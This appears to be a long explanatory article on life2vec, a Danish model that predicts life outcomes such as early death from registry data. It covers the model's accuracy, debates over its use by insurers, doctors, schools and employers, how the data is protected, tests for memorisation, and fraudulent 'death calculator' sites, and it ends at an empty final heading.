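# Sune Lehmann on privacy, misuse and regulation of models that predict human lives

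## What life2vec is and how well it predicts

Sune Lehmann is a professor at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), where he works on networks and complexity science. The title slide of his August 2025 talk, *life2vec*, also lists a chair in data science at the University of Copenhagen. He led the work on life2vec, a model that represents a person's life as a sequence of recorded events and predicts later outcomes, including early death. Germans Savcisens, the first author, developed it during his doctoral studies at DTU. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes the model. Nature Computational Science published the article online in December 2023, and it went viral. Lehmann has since spoken publicly about who should use such predictions and under what rules. How urgent those rules are depends partly on how good the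 predictions are.

### From register entries to a prediction

Life2vec draws on two sets of records that the Danish state keeps on its residents. A labour register has an entry for each taxable income a person receives, whether salary, student grant or pension, and the national patient register has one for each hospital contact. Savcisens and colleagues turned both into an artificial language in which each piece of information is a "word", or concept token. Occupations and diagnoses already have official codes, which carry over almost directly. For example, "work with archiving and copying", code 9210, becomes POS_9210. The researchers divided continuous quantities into bands, so income becomes one of 100 tokens, ordered from the lowest percentile to the highest. The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, of which 704 are diagnoses.

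The tokens from one register entry form a short "sentence". A schematic example in the paper has tokens for banking, the Danish town of Køge, an income around the 95th percentile and the job of manager. Each sentence also includes the person's age in whole years and the number of days since 1 January 2008, which are 28 and 140 in the example. A life-sequence starts with a sentence giving the person's sex, month and year of birth, and country of origin (Denmark or elsewhere), followed by the other sentences in date order. It can hold up to 2,560 tokens. About 1% of people have more than that, and their oldest events are left out.

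life2vec itself is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which learns how the items in a sequence relate to one another. Its closest relative is BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills gaps in a text. Training has two stages, and the first, pretraining, involves no question about anybody's future. The researchers pick 30% of the tokens in a sequence, blank out most of them, and have the network infer from the rest what stood there. In a tenth of cases they also swap the contents of events, so that the network has to learn what a plausible order looks like. Over many rounds each token acquires a position in a space of 280 dimensions, and tokens that play similar roles in people's lives end up close together. Nothing in the input marks the income tokens as a scale, yet the trained model lines up all 100 in the right order. The layout is also fairly stable. Three copies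 of the model, which started from different random settings and saw separate parts of the data, arrived at similar distances between tokens (rank correlations of about 0.66).

In the second stage, finetuning, the researchers replace the gap-filling layers with new ones for a single question and train the model further on people whose answer they know. The network now condenses each life-sequence into one list of numbers, a "person-summary", that keeps whatever helps answer that question. A different question needs new output layers and new labelled examples, but the model keeps its general knowledge of how jobs, incomes and illnesses are related. This is why the same base can serve many predictions, and why Lehmann calls it a foundation model for human lives. Each finetuned version answers only the question it was trained for. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which presents a model inspired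 by life2vec, points out that life2vec cannot generate a sequence of future events.

The life2vec dataset covers 3,252,086 people. The researchers kept only people aged 25 to 70 who were alive and resident in Denmark at the end of 2015, had at least twelve labour records that year, and had consistent entries for sex and birthday. For the mortality test they narrowed the ages to 35 to 65, which left 2,301,993 people. Accounts of the model often give the figure as six million, which is roughly the population of Denmark. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the same title, wrote of a nation of more than six million individuals, and *LifeSentence* (2026), on a later model by another group, still describes life2vec as trained on registry data covering six million citizens.

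### The mortality test

The researchers gave the model events from 2008 to the end of 2015 and had it predict whether a person would die within four years of 1 January 2016. They chose the age band because most people who die are older, which makes deaths within it hard to predict. They tested the model on 100,000 people whose records they had not used in training.

Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a set of yes/no predictions with what happened. With TP and TN for correct predictions of death and survival, and FP and FN for false alarms and missed deaths, it is

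(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin-flipper 0. Some people had emigrated or vanished from the registers, so nobody knows whether they died, and the researchers used a version corrected for this. life2vec scored 0.41, which they report as 11% above the best rival method. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* has the full comparison:

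| Method | Corrected Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 | 78.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 | 77.8% |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.149 | 63.9% |
| Life table (age and sex only) | 0.059 | 55.5% |
| Always "survives" | 0 | 50% |

The 11% is a ratio between two correlations. *LLMs As 'Crystal Ball'?*, an article about life2vec in Communications of the ACM, presented it as a gain in accuracy, but life2vec is one percentage point more accurate than the recurrent network (an older design that reads a sequence step by step). It beats the life table by a wide margin, which is a low bar because the table uses only age and sex.

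The data matter more than the choice between neural networks. When the researchers trained life2vec on labour records alone, with no diagnoses, it still scored 0.319. Someone without access to medical files could therefore learn a good deal about who will die early from income and employment histories. The model did less well on deaths further in the future and on older people. Its performance also differed greatly between people born in Denmark and people born abroad, which the researchers think may be because the data contain so few people born abroad.

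### What 78.8% means

The widely reported figure for life2vec was 78.8% accuracy, which Lehmann's group, the Social Complexity Lab (2023), explained in a Q&A a few days after publication. More than 95% of people in this age band survive the four years, so a program that always answered "survives" would be right that often but useless. To avoid rewarding that, the group scored the model as if the test set held 50,000 people who died and 50,000 who lived. Guessing would get 50% on such a set, compared with 78.8% for life2vec.

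A positive prediction is less reliable in a real population, where deaths are much rarer than survivals, than in a group split evenly between the two. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 people (3%) will die, and that a model is right 78.8% of the time both for them and for the survivors. It flags about 24 of the 30, but also 21.2% of the 970 survivors, which is about 206 people. Only about 10% of the roughly 230 people flagged die. The other 90% are false alarms, and the model misses about six deaths.

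The equal error rates are an assumption, which the published scores allow us to check roughly. The supplement also reports an F1 score of 0.443, which combines precision (the share of flagged people who do die) with recall (the share of deaths that the model flags). Together with the balanced accuracy of 78.8%, this score implies a precision of between about 28% and 36%, so roughly one in three people flagged in the test sample died. That is a higher share than in the illustration, but deaths were also more common in the sample, and a larger share of flags are false where fewer people die. Random guessing scored an F1 of 0.132 on the sample, which is possible only if at least 7% of the cases counted as deaths.

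Outside researchers interviewed for the Scientific American article *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* also had reservations about the figure. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton who studies the prediction of life outcomes, admired the novelty of the approach but found it hard to say how well the model's predictions match reality, because there is so little to compare them with and most people under 65 survive anyway. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke, would not put much weight on the prediction for any one person, which she saw as a limit of the whole field rather than a fault of Lehmann's team. Michael Ludkovski, who works on actuarial science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected that actuaries give a risk score with its uncertainty, whereas life2vec classifies people as dead or not dead.

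Ludkovski's objection is only partly right. The model does produce a probability, which the researchers turn into a yes or no using a threshold of 0.5. They also report a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, on which it scores 0.845, compared with 0.834 for the recurrent network and 0.650 for the life table. But an actuary also needs to know whether a stated risk of 20% comes true one time in five, which good ranking does not guarantee.

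### Emigration, personality and births

The second test was to predict whether a person would leave Denmark in the same period. Balanced accuracy was 73.1%, close to the mortality result, but the correlation was only 0.168. By the arithmetic used above, the F1 of 0.130 implies a precision of 7% or a little more, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged as future emigrants stayed.

To test predictions of personality, the researchers used questionnaire answers from members of a Danish panel study. The models predicted answers, on a five-point scale, to ten items about extraversion, such as "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings". life2vec did significantly better than the recurrent network on four of the ten. On another item, the recurrent network beat chance and life2vec did not. All the scores were below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so job and hospital records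 contain only a faint signal of personality. Savcisens and colleagues wrote that they had no prior reason to expect life2vec to beat recurrent networks, and that the model is interesting because of its general map of life events. In the preprint, they also credited much of the model's versatility to the dataset.

A larger test on other data supports them on that point. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), including Salganik and Savcisens, report a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the part that used national registers, with about four million people in the training data, a fine-tuned life2vec scored an F1 of 0.57. A language model given life histories written out as text also scored 0.57, and the winner, a well-established type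 of decision-tree ensemble, scored 0.59. A simple regression on a few demographic facts scored 0.19. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it flagged did have one.

Chance explains some of the shortfall. The organisers simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception and estimated that even a perfectly informed model would reach an F1 of at most 0.88 to 0.96 on the register data. Training on more people would have helped little, since gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 cases. The comparison is not quite fair to life2vec, because the competition left out medical records and predicted births rather than deaths. Still, the 2024 article had argued that detailed enough data give "a different picture" from an earlier study in which 160 teams found life outcomes hard to predict. In the competition, births remained hard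 to predict even with very detailed data.

Work on the idea continues, much of it in the Netherlands. Macanovic's talk announcement, *life outcome prediction with foundation models trained on population registry data*, describes a model of 18 million people in the Dutch population that performs about as well as the best models built for each single task. Salganik now works on a "Book of Life", which would turn Dutch registry data into written biographies for language models to learn from, according to Princeton University's *The Book of Life*. A general model that only equals the specialised ones is still useful because it can replace many of them. But the results so far suggest that an organisation with comparable records could get most of the accuracy from older methods.

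### The "death calculator"

Much of the press coverage misrepresented what life2vec can do. Lehmann told Communications of the ACM that a newspaper story crediting the model with "eerily exact accuracy" about an individual's death had set off "a loop of sensationalist garbage", and that he spent his winter holiday correcting it. The Social Complexity Lab answers "No!" when asked whether the algorithm can predict the day of a person's death or the age at which they will die. The group tested predictions of survival over four years, and only on the test data, not on everyone in Denmark. Websites with no connection to the group have still offered life2vec predictions to the public.

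Lehmann told the magazine that there is "no magic" in life2vec, and that such models find correlations in their data but cannot find anything the data leaves out. For example, in the mortality results, the researchers looked at the five deaths nearest the safest region among the people life2vec placed at low risk. Two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack, all causes that they would expect to be hard to foresee from a record of jobs and hospital visits.

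Lehmann accepts some responsibility for the misunderstanding. He chose death as the target to catch people's attention, and later said he might have picked something like income if he had known what would follow. In his August 2025 slides, he describes the mortality prediction as the part that "caused all the trouble" and calls it a tragedy that nobody understood what was great about the paper. He spends most of the talk on the map of life events, which he wants to search for unknown associations and hidden biases.

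## Use by insurers, employers and governments

Lehmann judges a forecast by who will use it and for what. He rejects the use of forecasts in insurance, hopes for uses in health care, and wants a public debate about cases such as identifying pupils who are likely to struggle at school. He does not think life2vec is ready for any of these uses. The Social Complexity Lab wrote in its December 2023 Q&A that researchers must first work out problems of privacy and bias, even for the purposes the lab welcomes.

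### Why Lehmann rules out insurance

The group says its work "should never be used" for insurance, because insurance relies on risk pooling. Nobody in a large group of people knows who will fall seriously ill, so it makes sense for everyone to pay a small amount into a common fund that supports those who do. Lehmann made the same argument to New Scientist, in remarks quoted in The Independent's *Death bot*. He said people can share the burden of misfortune because they share "the lack of knowledge" about who will suffer it.

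Suppose 10 of 1,000 people will fall ill next year, and each illness costs 100,000 kroner. The total is 1 million kroner, so each person pays a premium of 1,000 kroner, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. A perfect forecast would end this arrangement, because the 990 people who will stay healthy would have no reason to pay, and the other ten would each face the full cost of their own illness.

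Real forecasts are far from perfect. Suppose instead that a model flags 100 people and that five of the ten illnesses occur among them. Those five illnesses cost 500,000 kroner, or 5,000 per person in the flagged group. The other five also cost 500,000 kroner, but spread over the remaining 900 people, that is about 556 each.

| Insurer's forecast | Premium if flagged | Premium if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
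| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Partial: 100 flagged, 5 of them fall ill | 5,000 | about 556 |
| Perfect: 10 flagged, all fall ill | 100,000 | 0 |

The partial forecast can be useless to a person wondering about their own future and still be good enough for an insurer to set that person's premium. Of the 100 people flagged, 95 stay healthy, and the model misses half of the illnesses. But the insurer needs only the average cost of the group, which becomes more predictable as the group grows. Among 100 flagged customers, the number of illnesses would typically differ from the expected five by about two, which is a large error. Among 100,000, it would typically differ from the expected 5,000 by only about 70.

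life2vec could support an even wider gap. In the earlier illustration with 30 deaths among 1,000 people, about 10% of those flagged died within four years, compared with less than 1% of the rest. An insurer that set life insurance premiums on this basis alone would charge the flagged group more than ten times as much, although nine in ten of them would survive. The change from today's premiums would be smaller, because life insurers already take account of age and health.

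### The case for risk-based premiums

Insurers can reply that they have always classified risks. *Data use and data ethics*, which the consultancy Nextwork wrote for the industry association Insurance & Pension Denmark, develops this reply at length. It draws on interviews, workshops and a debate among about 250 people at the association's annual meeting in November 2018. Nextwork argues that insurance could not exist without data for pooling risks, and that many customers want a price that reflects their own risk. For example, a careful driver with a long record does not want to pay the same as someone who has just passed the test.

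They also question what solidarity in insurance means. Insurance moves money from people who had no misfortune to the few who did. It does not require charging everyone the same despite known differences in risk, though Danes accept that in the welfare state. On this view, people can still pool their risk after the partial forecast. The 100 flagged people share the cost of five illnesses, and each pays 5,000 kroner to avoid a possible bill of 100,000.

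This is a convincing reply to the wording of the Q&A. Pooling would end only if forecasts were perfect, and a partial forecast just changes how much each person pays. The remaining objection is about whether it is fair for people to pay nine times as much because of a record they mostly cannot change. Here the industry's own document gives Lehmann some support. According to Nextwork, most Danes accept higher car insurance premiums for the young but reject higher pension contributions for women, who live longer on average. They also don't think an academic who eats well and exercises daily should pay much less than a worker with an apparently riskier way of life. Premiums based on life2vec would come close to that last case, since the model can predict a good deal from jobs and incomes alone.

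A ban on forecasts also has a drawback if customers know more than the insurer. Suppose that the 1,000 people can find out whether the model flags them, but the insurer must charge everyone 1,000 kroner. The 900 who are not flagged would pay more than they cost to insure, so some will leave. If half of them do, the remaining 550 people cost 750,000 kroner to insure and the premium rises to about 1,364 kroner, which gives others a reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. At worst, only the flagged group stays, and each member pays 5,000 kroner, the same as if the insurer had used the forecast. For now, nobody can look up their own life2vec result, so the model does not create this problem.

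A competitor with better data could have the same effect. If a rival offered the 900 a premium of 600 kroner, the first insurer would keep 100 customers who pay 100,000 kroner in total and cost 500,000. Nextwork quotes Jon Jonsen, an executive at the Danish pension company PFA, who predicted that foreign insurers would capture the "super insurable" in this way, probably within five years. The evidence was thin. Nextwork pointed to Danish boat owners who insure abroad, but they do so partly because of a Danish tax on hull insurance. Still, in this example, an insurer who followed Lehmann's advice alone could lose the customers who are cheapest to insure. The advice works better as a rule for all insurers, or where nobody can leave the pool, as in tax-funded health care. Anette Høyrup of the Danish Consumer Council said at the 2018 meeting that foreign companies must also obey Danish law, though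 she was less sure about enforcement.

Nextwork recommends consent. It says customers should control their data and benefit from sharing it, and those who prefer not to share should have "a fair and realistic alternative". That alternative is hard to keep affordable. Suppose that 800 of the 900 low-risk people share their data and pay 556 kroner each. The other 100 refuse because they value their privacy, which leaves them in a group with the 100 flagged people. The premium in that group would be about 2,780 kroner, so the low-risk people who refused would pay five times as much as those who shared.

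Risk-based prices can also help people who are likely to die early. An annuity pays an income for life, so these people cost the provider less and could receive more each month. If everyone gets the same terms, people who die early subsidise those who live longer. Lehmann's objection therefore fits health and life insurance better than annuities, but the Q&A does not distinguish between them.

### Signs of interest from insurers

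Pernille Tranberg, a Danish data ethics expert, thinks similar methods are already in use. In an AFP interview published as The Local's *The Danish AI algorithm designed to predict life and death*, she said that insurance companies "probably" sort people into groups by, for example, chronic disease. She warned that predictions could lead to higher premiums, refused loans or even denial of public health care to people predicted to die anyway. She named no company, and grouping customers by disease is an ordinary part of underwriting, in which insurers decide whom to cover and at what price, and does not require a model like life2vec.

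Her warning about loans needs a different argument from the one about insurance. One question in the Q&A covers both, but the answer on risk pooling applies only to insurance. When a bank refuses a loan because of a forecast, the injustice lies in the errors and the consequences for the person refused, since the bank does not break up a shared fund in the way an insurer would. Only about one in three people flagged in life2vec's mortality test died, so a bank that relied on it would have turned away about two survivors for each person who died.

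There is firmer evidence that insurers want data for this kind of work. UK Biobank, a publicly funded research database, holds health records of more than half a million people. *Asserting the public interest in health data*, by Metcalf and Sadowski, reports that it has shared data with private insurance companies that wanted to develop AI systems for analysing risk and predicting health. UK Biobank says that insurance research is in the public interest and that removing identifying details protects participants from discrimination. Metcalf and Sadowski dispute both points. In their view, insurers use such data to find new categories of risk, which they can then apply to people who never took part. Removing names does not protect someone whose premium rises because strangers with similar records fell ill. Metcalf and Sadowski argue that insurers' use of the data could increase health inequality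 and reduce access to insurance, but they do not measure an effect on premiums.

Some researchers offer their forecasts directly to insurers. Stanford University's *Machine Learning Driven Accurate Lifespan Prediction from Electronic Health Records* is a licensing notice for a model that uses a patient's whole health record to estimate the number of months until death. The model also compares this estimate with other people of the same age and shows which recorded events influenced it most. The notice recommends the model for making life insurance decisions in minutes instead of weeks and for better "risk segmentation" (dividing customers more finely by risk). It claims much better accuracy than common actuarial methods but gives no figures, and it names no insurer that has bought or used the model.

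Dan Ryan, director of demographic science at Just Group, a British company that sells retirement products, showed life2vec to a Finnish mortality seminar as an introduction to AI in mortality research (Ryan 2025, *Transforming mortality research through Artificial Intelligence*). In his slides, he lists better information for pricing and setting aside reserves among the reasons AI on health records matters to actuaries. He makes this point about the wider field, and the slides do not propose using life2vec to price policies.

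A forecast may not need a long record. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Copenhagen presented a model that estimates a patient's risk of death from a photograph of the face. McRae (2026) reports in *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death* that the model learned from nearly 28,000 hospital photos. Staff at the emergency department of Herlev Hospital, near Copenhagen, had taken the photos to avoid mixing up patients. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), the model was 34% better at predicting early death than the score staff now calculate from breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other signs.

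Photographs are much easier to obtain than Danish registry data, so the result is relevant to Lehmann's worry. But the model was trained on photographs of people who had just arrived at an emergency department, and it predicts death no more than a month ahead. Nobody has shown that it works on a healthy person's picture in an insurance application. The researchers developed it for hospitals, and they want more studies before anyone relies on it even there.

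### Health care

The Copenhagen model also shows why Lehmann is more hopeful about medicine. Among patients whom staff had rated as low-risk, it identified a group whose risk of death was more than thirteen times higher, 凤凰网 reports. An insurer would use this kind of information to raise prices, but it could help a hospital prevent deaths by watching those patients more closely or ordering further tests.

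The Social Complexity Lab sees the clearest case for life2vec in health care, because earlier diagnosis can make many diseases less severe. In Northeastern University's *A new AI model can predict human lifespan, researchers say*, Lehmann says he wants a doctor to receive the forecast and use it to guide the patient. He does not mean sending people text messages warning that they will get cancer unless they change something. Scientific American reports that doctors have already asked him for health versions of life2vec, including one that could reveal risk factors for rare diseases across a population.

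Lehmann also suggests combining life2vec with a medical test. His example in Communications of the ACM is a retinal photograph that doctors use to estimate the risk of Alzheimer's disease. He would bet that adding the person-summary, life2vec's condensed list of numbers for one life, would make the estimate more accurate. His group had not tried it, but researchers could easily test the idea by comparing predictions with and without the summary on the same patients.

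A doctor's involvement does not make the predictions more accurate, so most of the alarms would still be false. A false alarm does less harm in a clinic than in an insurance office if it leads to a conversation or a blood test, but more if it leads to months of anxiety or a risky procedure. A forecast of death from any cause also gives a doctor little idea of what to look for. The strongest medical use would be a version for one disease that doctors can detect and treat early, tested in trials that measure whether patients benefit. Christina Silcox, the Duke health policy researcher, told Scientific American that each new use of life2vec would need thorough testing. Developers would also have to keep checking for data drift, where old patterns stop holding, for example after a medical advance.

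Health care and insurance are also harder to keep apart than Lehmann's division suggests. According to the Stanford University notice, life insurers traditionally ask for statements from an applicant's doctor, so a forecast in a patient's file could reach the insurer unless a rule prevents it. Forecasts could also be misused within public health care, where Lehmann places most hope. A public health service has to work within a budget, and Tranberg fears that people could lose treatment because they are "going to die anyway". Preventing this would require rules on what a hospital may do with a forecast, as well as on who may see it.

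### Schools and public authorities

The Social Complexity Lab has no settled view on some uses that fall between medicine and insurance. Its example is a model that identifies children likely to struggle in school, so that they can get help. "Maybe it's a good idea, maybe not – honest people could disagree", the group wrote, and it called for a public discussion.

The Q&A does not spell out the arguments for and against, but they are easy to infer. Early help may work better than help after a child has failed, and a model might identify children whom teachers overlook. But a flag could also lower a teacher's expectations and so contribute to the predicted failure. Much depends on how the school responds, since wrongly placing a child in a slower class could do much more harm than giving unneeded reading lessons. Testing life2vec could not settle the question because its training data cover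 only people aged 25 to 70. Someone would have to build and test a new model on children's records.

Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and co-author of the life2vec article, takes a stricter view of individual predictions. She told the university that the tool "shouldn't be used for prediction on real people", because it reflects one dataset about one population. Denmark has its own culture, laws and social rules, so the same approach might not work in the United States. She would use the model as an "observatory of society", to study how a country's policies and rules affect its people. For example, a ministry could learn that people in some occupation die unusually early and look into their working conditions, without scoring any individual worker.

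She does see promise in health care, partly because people there can be held accountable. This is hard to reconcile with her general rule, since a doctor who passes on a forecast is making a prediction about a real person. Lehmann's plan for doctors goes further than hers. They disagree less if her rule applies to the present model and his plan to later versions, which would need more work, according to the Q&A.

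To warn about governments, she mentions a Dutch fraud assessment algorithm but doesn't name it. The best-known Dutch case concerns childcare benefits. The tax authority used a risk model to select claims for closer checks, and foreign nationality could raise a claimant's score. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh rules, and officials who applied them without mercy, also contributed. But the case shows how a score meant to select claims for checking can lead officials to suspect a particular person, who then has to prove their innocence.

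Other governments also use predictions about individuals or neighbourhoods. According to Scientific American, American courts use algorithms in sentencing, police forces use them to decide where to send officers, and the US tax service uses machine learning to help choose whom to audit. Bias and inaccuracy have been recurring problems in all three. Lehmann nevertheless hopes, in DailyAI's paraphrase, that early detection of health and social problems could help governments reduce inequality. Eliassi-Rad's observatory would serve that aim with less risk to individuals, at least where the remedy is a change of policy rather than help for a particular person.

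### Employers

Lehmann has said much less about employers. In the Q&A and his interviews with Northeastern University, AFP and Scientific American, he takes no position on using such models to hire, promote or dismiss people. His argument about insurance does not apply to an employer choosing between applicants, because the employer is not running a shared fund against misfortune.

The arithmetic behind the insurance example also applies to hiring. An employer with many applicants can gain from a forecast that is only slightly better than chance, while the people it wrongly rejects miss out on a job. In life2vec's emigration test, a company that turned down everyone the model predicted would leave Denmark would have been wrong about more than nine in ten of them. Rejected applicants would rarely learn that a forecast had played a part, so they would have little chance of discovering the mistake.

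Lehmann comes closest to the subject when he proposes using the model for research. He told Scientific American that it could reveal hidden biases in society, such as unexpected links between people's career progress and their age or country of origin. Such research would use the predictions to study the labour market as a whole, and could give applicants and regulators evidence of discrimination by employers.

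## How the registry data is protected and why the model is not public

Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, holds both the trained life2vec model and the registry data, so an insurer or employer would need access before using the model. Savcisens and colleagues describe four safeguards: the data had no direct identifiers when the researchers received it, the analysis took place at Statistics Denmark, the office logs all access, and the data may be used only for scientific and statistical purposes.

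### Pseudonymised, not anonymous

The researchers did not see names, addresses or civil registration numbers. Statistics Denmark replaces the real identifiers with serial numbers that carry no information, according to its *Data Confidentiality Policy* (2023). Each project normally gets its own key so that outside users cannot link a person's records across projects, according to the longer Danish edition, *Datafortrolighedspolitik* (2023).

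Savcisens and colleagues describe the data as "pseudonymized". Press reports often call it anonymised, as AFP did in a story that The Star published as *How long you got?*, but pseudonymisation is a weaker protection. Nobody can reasonably trace anonymous data to a person, so European data protection law does not cover it. Pseudonymised data still has one record per person. Whoever holds the key can restore the identity, and someone without the key may be able to recognise the person from the details of their life.

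A rough calculation shows how easily someone could be identified from the data. If the 3.25 million people in the dataset, aged 25 to 70, were spread evenly, about 2,950 of them would share any given sex, birth month and birth year. Denmark has 98 municipalities, so only about 30 would also live in the same one. Adding income percentile lowers the average to 0.3. People are not spread evenly, so many in Copenhagen would still match someone else on all these details. But a life-sequence also covers up to eight years of jobs, moves and hospital contacts. A former colleague who knew when someone changed jobs and moved house might find that person's sequence and read the diagnoses in it.

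Statistics Denmark takes the same view. Its *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022) gives the example of a table of people's sex, income, residence and age. Even without serial numbers, the table counts as microdata, the office's term for data about individual people or companies.

### Access through Statistics Denmark's servers

Researchers can log in to Statistics Denmark's servers from their workplace or home. Its *Rules for working with microdata* forbid them to work in public places, photograph the screen or try to identify anyone in the data, including themselves.

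Only results may leave the servers. Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results*, each table cell must normally cover at least three people, and software scans files for microdata before transfer. Staff also check a random 10% of transferred files and samples of large files, files the software flagged and files it could not scan. Staff checks can happen after a file has left, so they may find a leak too late to prevent it.

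The penalties also apply to institutions. Under the 2022 rules, the user and the whole institution normally lose access for a month after a first accidental transfer of microdata, which gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff. A user who transfers data in a deliberate attempt to identify someone faces permanent exclusion. Logging helps to trace misuse, but someone who merely recognises a neighbour on the screen may leave no sign in the log.

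### Permitted uses and users

Statistics Denmark does not allow the use of its data for administrative, legal or tax purposes, or for checking on individuals. Savcisens and colleagues apply the same principle to life2vec and prohibit its use for automated decisions about individuals, for profiling (automated assessment of a particular person), or for extracting individual records that the model may have memorised. Aggregate results, including those based on its predictions, may inform research and policy, but the researchers want an audit of the model's fairness and explainability before any such use in policy.

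The supplement includes a model card, which describes the model's intended uses. The card lists the licence as "Not for public use or distribution" and rules out deployment in government or private institutions. These terms suit Eliassi-Rad's "observatory of society", but they exclude Lehmann's plan to give doctors forecasts about their patients. A medical version would need data and permissions that allow its use in treatment.

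Government agencies, non-governmental organisations and private companies can all apply for access to the underlying data. Under Statistics Denmark's *Authorisation of institutions*, an applicant must have a responsible manager and at least three people with experience of large datasets, and a private research unit must have existed for at least a year. More than 500 institutions and 4,000 active users had access in 2025, according to *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025), an abstract for a statistics congress. Most users were researchers at universities, hospitals and similar institutions.

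According to Statistics Denmark, ministries, regions and municipalities can get access to all the data relevant to their work without describing each project. They too may use the data only for statistical or scientific analysis and take out only aggregate results.

The published conditions do not exclude insurers. An insurer could not look up a customer, and would have to show that its project was in the public interest. But a table of death rates by occupation and income could support the kind of risk classification that Metcalf and Sadowski criticise, even though it contains no individual records.

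### Consent and the research exemption

The people in the registry data did not agree to take part in life2vec. Public authorities must supply Statistics Denmark with the records it needs, and employers also have a duty to report. By contrast, the panel members who answered the personality test had volunteered. They received feedback on their answers and a chance to win a 5,000-kroner gift card.

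Savcisens and colleagues write that their use of the data was partly exempt from the GDPR, the European data protection law, because life2vec served scientific and statistical purposes. The exemption included the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their personal data erased on request. The Danish Data Protection Act also removes people's rights to see or correct data used only for research or statistics, or to object to its use. In practice, a resident who dislikes the idea of a model that predicts early death cannot opt out. The study also did not need approval from a research ethics committee, since it used existing administrative records.

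The exemption has a good scientific reason. Asking more than three million people for consent would be costly, and those who refused would probably differ from those who agreed. Leaving them out would make the results less accurate and could hide the inequalities that researchers hope to find. Erasing someone's data after training is also difficult, because deleting a record from the register does not remove its influence on the model. Researchers might have to retrain the model.

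Still, residents give up control over their data in exchange for a promise that nobody will use it to make decisions about them, so the fairness of the exemption depends on how reliable that promise is.

### Memorisation

In its December 2023 Q&A, the Social Complexity Lab wrote that it had not yet shared life2vec because language models can memorise and leak data. The lab was working on ways to share the model with other researchers but had to study this problem first.

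A model trained to fill gaps should learn general patterns, such as which diagnoses are common in which jobs. It may also retain details of particular people, especially if their records are unusual or are repeated many times. Because life2vec can fill in blanks, an attacker who knew most of someone's history could in principle leave a diagnosis blank and see what the model predicted. A correct prediction would not prove memorisation, because the rest of the history might make that diagnosis likely anyway.

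Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that models trained on hospital records may expose private information even when the records meet legal standards of de-identification. They propose tests for models that outsiders can only query, including tests of the risk to individual patients.

*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests on models trained on the records of 228,508 patients. These models continue a patient's history one token at a time. Each test compared patients from the training data with patients the model had never seen.

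To test for memorisation, the researchers first gave the model part of a patient's history and had it reconstruct the next 100 tokens. It did at most 0.7 percentage points better on training patients than on others. Next, they chose patients with a diagnosis of depression and gave the model just enough of each history to single out the patient, leaving out the diagnosis. The best version of the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so there was no sign of a leak. This second test could have missed some memorisation, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis often came much later in the record.

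The third test used random labels so that good guesses could not be mistaken for memorisation. The researchers added a label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and trained a separate model on the result. A medical history cannot predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels better than chance must have memorised something. Given one training patient with each label, the model ranked the pair correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for patients it had not seen. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, but the full-size model showed only weak memorisation.

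These results are mildly reassuring about life2vec, and so is the way it was trained. According to the supplement by Savcisens and colleagues, pretraining consisted of 30 rounds, each with 30,000 randomly chosen life-sequences. That makes 900,000 sequences from a training set of 2,276,460 people, so about two-thirds of them would never have been chosen. The researchers also randomly removed events and shifted dates, which makes exact recall harder. However, they finetuned the mortality model on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals. Since deaths are rare, the records of people who died probably came up much more often than those of survivors.

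None of this replaces a test of life2vec itself. An attacker would also have an advantage over someone attacking a hospital model, who may not know whether a person was ever a patient there. Most working-age residents of Denmark are in the life2vec dataset, and 70% of those were in the training set. Nobody could recall the released copies if a better attack appeared later. Lehmann's group was right to wait, but the evidence supports testing the model before release rather than keeping it closed permanently.

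Sharing the trained model would also need special permission, because the file types that Statistics Denmark approves for transfer include spreadsheets, documents, images and program code, but none of the usual formats for neural networks. In principle, other researchers can get access to the model through the office's research scheme, which keeps it on the office's servers. The source code is public, and *life2vec light* (Savcisens, 2024) provides a smaller version that runs on made-up data. Outsiders can use this version to study the method, but not to make predictions about real people in Denmark.

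### Fake death calculators

Other people soon exploited the publicity. Black Dot Research's fact-check *Can a new AI accurately predict human deaths?* (2023) examined an "AI Death Calculator" that used the life2vec name. The page dated from 20 December 2023, two days after the life2vec article appeared, and invited visitors to enter personal information for a free prediction. Attempts to use it led to an unrelated adult chatbot. Black Dot Research suspected that the site was promoting another product or collecting data through its sign-up form.

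The Social Complexity Lab named the site in its Q&A, called such sites fraudulent and told readers to be careful. It added that nobody can access the real model online. The confidentiality rules could not protect visitors to the site, who were giving their own data to strangers.

### Trust in the Danish government

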